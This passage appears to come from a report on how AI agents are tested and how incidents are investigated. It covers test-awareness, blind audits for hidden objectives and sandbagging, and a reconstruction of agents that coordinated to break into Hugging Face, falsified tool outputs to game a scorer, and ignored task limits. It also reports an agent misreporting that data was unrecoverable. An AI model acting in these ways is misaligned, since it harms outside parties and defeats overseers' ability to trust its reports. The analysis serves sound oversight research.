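In practice, the probabilities come from sampling, so the zero-failure bound applies here too. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label "invoice". With 95% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 0.997 and $p_B$ at most 0.003, which gives

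$$R \approx \frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.75 + 2.75) \approx 1.37.$$

Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a change of size $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If an attacker instead spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.0035 per value, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

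The noise also makes classification harder. For 49% of images in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' method gave the correct label and guaranteed that it would stay the same under changes up to size 0.5. A wrong label can also have a valid certificate, because the guarantee is only that the label won't change.

Variants for text typically limit the number of words or characters that an attacker may change, which could help against small edits to a known document. But the person attacking the email agent writes a new document that doesn't have to resemble any original. Against such attacks, an operator still has to rely on tests, or on a gateway that limits what the agent can do after the attack succeeds.

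### One model, many failure rates

A model that never fails one test can still fail a similar one. The table shows the failure rates of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four tests of whether a model stays within its limits.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts a reviewing model's refusal of a command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Respects access errors and content warnings | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
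| Leaves alone a planted target outside its task (a honeypot) | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Leaves alone simulated internet targets outside its task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), put the two models in the opposite order from OpenAI's. Someone who read only the honeypot result would conclude that Astra had learned to leave other people's systems alone. Both tests give a model a very difficult security exercise and the chance to attack something it shouldn't, but the target and the surroundings differ.

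OpenAI says the honeypot test behind its zero result covers two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. The older model's figure also depends on the setting. It is 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort, while OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test.

AISI's result changed sharply when the testers edited the instructions. In the simulation, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), according to OpenAI. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked them in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large.

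The system card's 12% also differs from the 29.2% that AISI published later in September. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the difference. The figures may count different things or come from different versions of the test. Anyone who quotes either figure should therefore give its source and the instructions used.

Other conditions probably mattered too. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Astra asked for permission in 81% of the runs, but it got only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A person who replied "no" might have stopped many of those attacks. The test is more informative about an agent that works unattended with vague limits than about one with a supervisor and a working gateway.

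Apollo's results show that an upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from a test with no failures, can be correct for the conditions tested but far too low for others. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. Without that explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about eleven times the bound.

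Time limits can reverse a test's result. In December 2026, AISI reported a test on a hardened simulated company network, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so it would have failed at least half of those runs under a 24-hour limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours.

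The network was also easier to attack than a real one might be. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, some Windows protections were off, and no security staff responded to alerts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the earlier model, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true because "hardened" described different systems, and the testers may have allowed different amounts of time.

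### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be taking a test. Apollo found this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

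If half of the email agent's 3,000 trials contained such a remark and the testers discarded them, 1,500 would remain and the upper bound would rise to 0.2%. The bigger problem is that the remaining trials may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The discarded trials may also be the ones with the most suspicious documents, which are the most important to test.

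A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it knew that nobody could be harmed, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. However, in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they acted outside their limits. A model that attacks only when it believes its environment is simulated could therefore still do real harm. AISI was still studying the effect of test recognition when OpenAI published the card.

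Testers can try to make the setting more realistic. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra continued real work by the company's own staff. Its reasoning still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either Astra or its predecessor showed such awareness, Astra had 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, about the same as the 53% reduction before the exclusion. This suggests that awareness expressed in the reasoning didn't cause the reduction, but it can't rule out awareness that neither model wrote down.

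It is also hard to hide who is running a test. AISI placed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Blind audits and the testers' access

The usual adversarial test can't show how many flaws the testers missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Blind audits address this by having one team plant a flaw in a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. Tests on edited logs and altered agent records use planted changes for the same reason.

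In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scored its answers during training, even where this made the answers worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

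This suggests that access matters, but four teams are very few. Even if access had made no difference and exactly one team had failed, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill. Searching the training data helps an auditor only if the data contain traces of the flaw, as they did here.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reported a less encouraging result. Auditors couldn't reliably distinguish models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, from the others. One team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify the ones that did. AISI ran the exercise and evaluated ten detection methods.

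Methods that used only the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on the test task was effective at bringing out hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding any, which made them look as if they had been. This method requires access that outside testers often lack. More access helped the auditors recover abilities but didn't give them a reliable way to tell which models had been hiding them.

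In practice, testers get much less than full access to weights and training data. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and on two of those days it could read the model's reasoning in large volumes of samples. It had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. A report of an outside test should state such limits next to the result, because Apollo's finding of little misbehaviour is weaker evidence after three days of testing than it would be after three months.

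Planted flaws have a weakness of their own, since the act of planting can leave marks that a natural flaw wouldn't have. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real agent runs and set five conditions for using them as evidence:

- the fault corresponds to a documented type of failure;
- a program that looks only for marks of the editing can't easily find it;
- the edited runs otherwise resemble the clean ones;
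- the label doesn't depend on any detection method;
- people confirm that the fault is real.

One set of faults failed because a simple program found every fault from a mark left by the editing. The other set lacked that mark, but three of the five conditions remained undecided, and people hadn't yet confirmed the faults in either set. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat neither set as evidence. The same doubt applies to a blind audit of a model, because success at finding a planted objective may partly depend on how the organisers planted it.

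### Comparing a score with a trivial baseline

Even a test with natural examples can produce an impressive score that means little. One part of CatchBench tests methods for finding excess permissions in an agent's configuration, such as the ability to delete files when its task only requires reading them. It covers 1,187 configurations from six sources. The score is F1, which combines the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of the permissions that a method flags as excess:

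$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The combined rules, a scanner that joins five simple checks, score 0.654, compared with 0.601 for a rule that flags every permission. Flagging everything gives perfect recall but requires no understanding of the task. Without this comparison, a reader might think the scanner is right about two thirds of the time.

By the formula, a score of 0.601 with perfect recall means that about 43% of the permissions are excess. Out of 1,000 permissions, flagging everything would therefore produce 430 correct flags and 570 false alarms. The scanner's combined rules have a recall of 0.910, and their score implies a precision of about 0.51, so they would produce about 391 correct flags and 375 false alarms. Compared with flagging everything, they would spare an engineer nearly 200 false alarms but miss 39 excess permissions.

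The overall score also hides large differences between the sources. Zhao and colleagues give the breakdown in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

| Source of configurations | Flag everything | Combined rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| crewai | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| injecagent | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| sweagent | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All | 0.601 | 0.654 |

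The scanner's score of 0.644 on mcp is slightly worse than flagging everything. Its score on n8n is much lower, at 0.411, but is a real improvement over flagging everything, which produces mostly false alarms there because few permissions are excess. A buyer who compared only the scanner's own scores would wrongly conclude that it works better on mcp.

The scanner's best result, 0.961 on injecagent, is also the least trustworthy. In injecagent, the permission the task needs is always listed first, so a rule based only on list order finds all 510 excess permissions without a mistake. A high score there therefore doesn't show that a method can judge what an agent needs.

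Labelling can also inflate scores. For three of the sources, a permission counts as excess only if two language models agree. Either of those models would have perfect recall if tested, because it would already have flagged every permission labelled as excess. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested a different model, which scored 0.695 against 0.648 for the scanner on the 1,182 configurations that both assessed. The models may still share judgements that people would reject. Before relying on any of these methods, an operator should try it on some of its own configurations, have people label the excess permissions, and compare the method's score with the score from flagging everything.

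## Reconstructing what happened after an agent incident

After a real incident, investigators have to work out what happened from whatever records survive. Nobody already knows the right answer, as the organisers do in a test with planted faults.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but hundreds of them coordinated through an internal server that supplies software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August. On the same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*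 (2026), which it wrote with Redwood Research after staff from both organisations had spent six days at OpenAI.

### Four sets of records

| Record | Who wrote it | Who could read it | What it established | What stayed uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages on the package server | The agents | Other agents on the server, and OpenAI | How agents shared credentials and divided the work | Whether agents had altered or deleted messages |
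| About 1,300 transcripts, including reasoning | OpenAI's evaluation system | OpenAI, and the outside investigators on its premises | Which agent took which action, and what it wrote beforehand | What was in the missing parts, and whether all the recorded outputs were genuine |
| Security alerts | OpenAI's monitoring tools | OpenAI's security staff | That agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems | Whether they had harmed anyone outside |
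| Records of the intrusion | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shared findings with OpenAI | Which credentials the intruder had taken | At first, who the intruder was |

Hugging Face's records connected the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that this had already happened. Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. This match was strong evidence because Hugging Face had no stake in protecting OpenAI and had kept its own record of the same events.

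### Alerts that people saw and misjudged

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack nine days after an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By its own account, it had relevant records well before it made the connection.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
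| 5 July | An alert after the server failed, and signs that agents had gained administrator access | Took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run | Investigated, and found the connection the next day |

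OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Responders had already identified the board on 27 June, but that information had not reached those leaders. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

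The transcripts could also have helped sooner. OpenAI describes its reviews of the agents' reasoning as retrospective, and now plans to monitor reasoning more widely. It also tested its auto-review system, a model that checks risky actions before agents take them, on some of the transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This suggests that the evidence could have been recognised at the time. A warning might still not have stopped the attack, since people had investigated the alert of 27 June and let the run continue.

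Two other delays in 2026 were longer. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached outside organisations in evaluations dating back to April, and OpenAI learned in August that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed in June. Each delay could mean that no record existed, that nobody had read the record, or that somebody had read it and misjudged it. These problems have different remedies, because more logging won't help a company that doesn't read its existing logs. The dates alone don't show which problem occurred, so a company would also have to state when its systems wrote each relevant record and when a person first examined it, as OpenAI largely did for its Hugging Face alerts.

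Collecting evidence late also makes it less reliable. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the server, which would have made it fairly easy to change old messages. METR found only failed attempts to edit or delete messages. It thinks material changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. Daily copies of the board, stored elsewhere, would have shown whether old messages had been changed during the period the copies covered.

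Repairs can remove evidence as well. OpenAI told METR that switching to a fresh server on 6 July had erased the earlier messages. OpenAI wrote in its report that it had preserved the old server's storage, so a copy may still exist. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July.

### Counting agents and messages

METR reports three numbers, none of which came directly from a log: roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

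OpenAI counted the agents by searching the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address, together with the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 runs, of which 1,074 were of an internal research model and 122 were of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent counts towards this total even if it hardly used the board.

Counting messages was harder, because the relevant part of the server held about 20 million entries. Around 1.2 million began with the agents' usual prefix, but most were fragments of files, and a single file could span hundreds or thousands of entries. METR's programs grouped 1,048,169 fragments into 5,855 files and found tens of thousands of other messages. METR reports about 63,000 of these in its text, but the categories in its table add up to about 70,000. The headline figure of more than 70,000 is reasonable on either count once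 the files and some unclassified entries are included.

Another method, which started from the transcripts, counted about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages. METR thinks this is too many, partly because it includes messages that agents tried but failed to post. A claim about the number of messages therefore needs to define "message", since the count for the same board could be 1.2 million, 110,000 or 70,000.

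The figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's judgement. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and mark actions that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. Stricter criteria would give a smaller number.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time, for instance in a reply from a website. To check the method, it hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test was also easier than the real task because known times tend to cluster. The order of events is therefore reliable in most places, but not in stretches with few known times or near the start and end of a run.

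### Using one record to test another

METR first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the transcripts from the first search. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. The investigators had been working with a minority of the evidence, which they could tell only because they could check the transcripts against the board.

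OpenAI then supplied the larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that sent them. It linked another six to an agent in the set without finding the action, and couldn't identify the author of the remaining one.

METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim. If one message in a sample of 100 has no known author, the 95% upper bound on the share of such messages is about 4.7%, so the agents in the set might account for only slightly more than 95% of messages. METR estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity. The rest is missing because some transcripts end early and others lost recent events when an agent's computing environment reset.

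This test can't detect agents that never used the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package server, but agents also exchanged files through outside services. METR's scans suggest that these other channels carried a small minority of the communication.

### What the written reasoning was used for

The agents' reasoning helps show whether they knew they were going beyond their task, as it did in the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts for such awareness and often found it. It found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

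The reasoning also includes options that agents considered but did not act on. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so. An action log would show that nobody received a warning, but not that a few agents had considered giving one.

Motives are much harder to establish. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would have let them pass the benchmark. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, publishing the same day, says the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the program that scored the benchmark.

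METR's main numbers come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A model tagged every motive each agent expressed, so one agent could have several tags.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
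| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scoring program to around 60 agents and solutions or transcripts to roughly 30. METR says the two were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn how the scoring worked. METR also had no time to inspect the classifications carefully. There is good evidence that most of these agents expressed an interest in the scoring program, but considerably weaker evidence that this was the main reason for the attack as a whole, especially since the search for credentials began with an agent that wanted a restricted dataset. Both conclusions assume that the agents' reasoning was faithful.

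### When the agent's account is false

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a project by Jason Lemkin, a technology investor. Lemkin reported that the agent told him the data couldn't be restored, and that he then recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Only an attempt to restore the database could test the agent's claim. An investigator who accepted the claim as a technical finding would have recorded a permanent loss.

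In the Hugging Face transcripts, the problem extends beyond agents' explanations to the recorded output of their tools. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had falsified a tool call. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for something else to run. The falsifications that METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents seemed to be trying to deceive the benchmark's scoring program, not people. METR acknowledges that a more skilful falsification might be impossible to detect from the transcript.

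OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. METR says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate log, but neither report explains the difference. METR gives a count and an example, so its claim is better supported. As in the tests by Dai and colleagues, a hash chain would not have exposed the false outputs.

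METR also had to be cautious about its own AI analysts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early scan for deception missed the falsified tool calls.

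GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look like a harmless diagnostic, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the model was lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Using a model from another developer for part of the work would have been a sensible check.

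### What outside investigators could not do

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't test a suspected cause by rerunning an agent without a particular message from the board. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI also set the scope. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's response. The account of the missed alerts therefore comes from OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of what the models did on its network.

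OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, but readers can't check this.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders investigating future incidents to have more access, so that they can run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, so the question of access will come up again.

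### Recovering authorship without logs

The Hugging Face investigators had too much material to read. In other cases the logs are missing, for example because someone copied an agent's text into a ticketing system that discards information about its origin. Nian and colleagues tested a method for such cases called implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature in the text as each agent writes it.

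Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely the model is to choose certain words. An auditor with the keys can slide a window along the finished text, measure which signature fits best, and mark a boundary where the best fit changes. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an agent's key favours half the possible words at each point, and the agent picks a favoured word 60% of the time instead of 50%. In a passage of $n$ words, the excess of favoured words, measured in standard deviations of what chance would produce, is

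$$z = \frac{0.6n - 0.5n}{\sqrt{0.25n}} = 0.2\sqrt{n}.$$

Long reports are much easier to attribute than short messages. The excess grows from one standard deviation in 25 words, which chance often produces, to four in 400 words, which is hard to explain by chance.

The experiments used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The researchers removed the agents' names, the boundaries between their contributions and the logs of which agent had called which, then tried to work out from the final text which agent had written each part.

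| What they measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens attributed to the right agent | 81.8% to 86.7% |
| Overlap between recovered and true segments | 0.814 to 0.843 |
| Similarity between the recovered and true order of contributions | 0.912 to 0.949 |

Overlap here means the length two segments share divided by the total length they cover together. If an agent wrote words 1 to 100 and the method assigned it words 11 to 110, the overlap would be 90/110, or about 0.82. An auditor could usually tell who wrote the middle of a passage but might get the edges wrong.

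Attribution was much worse in a separate test that removed every agent identifier. The method scored 21.51% to 24.45% on agent-level attribution, well above the alternatives' 0 to 4.17% but far too unreliable for assigning blame. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, although the alternatives' very low scores suggest that this measure is stricter than checking a simple guess.

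The method works only if the operator added the signatures when the agents wrote the text, so it can't be applied to an old incident that lacks them. It also recovers the order of contributions in the finished text, which may differ from the order in which the agents communicated. For the disputed email, it might show that a particular agent wrote the sentence with the customer's data, but not who approved the email, whether the agent had followed the policy, or what it had read first. Nian and colleagues therefore don't consider recovery a substitute for good logging.

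In one Hugging Face transcript, a reset had wiped part of an agent's run, including its own memory of it, but the messages it had sent were still on the board. The agent later read them and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. METR could infer from the messages that the agent had been active during the gap and what it had told the others, but the reasoning behind them was lost. An investigator with access to the model could restart the agent from the last saved point, but that would produce a new run, which might reach the same messages for different reasons.
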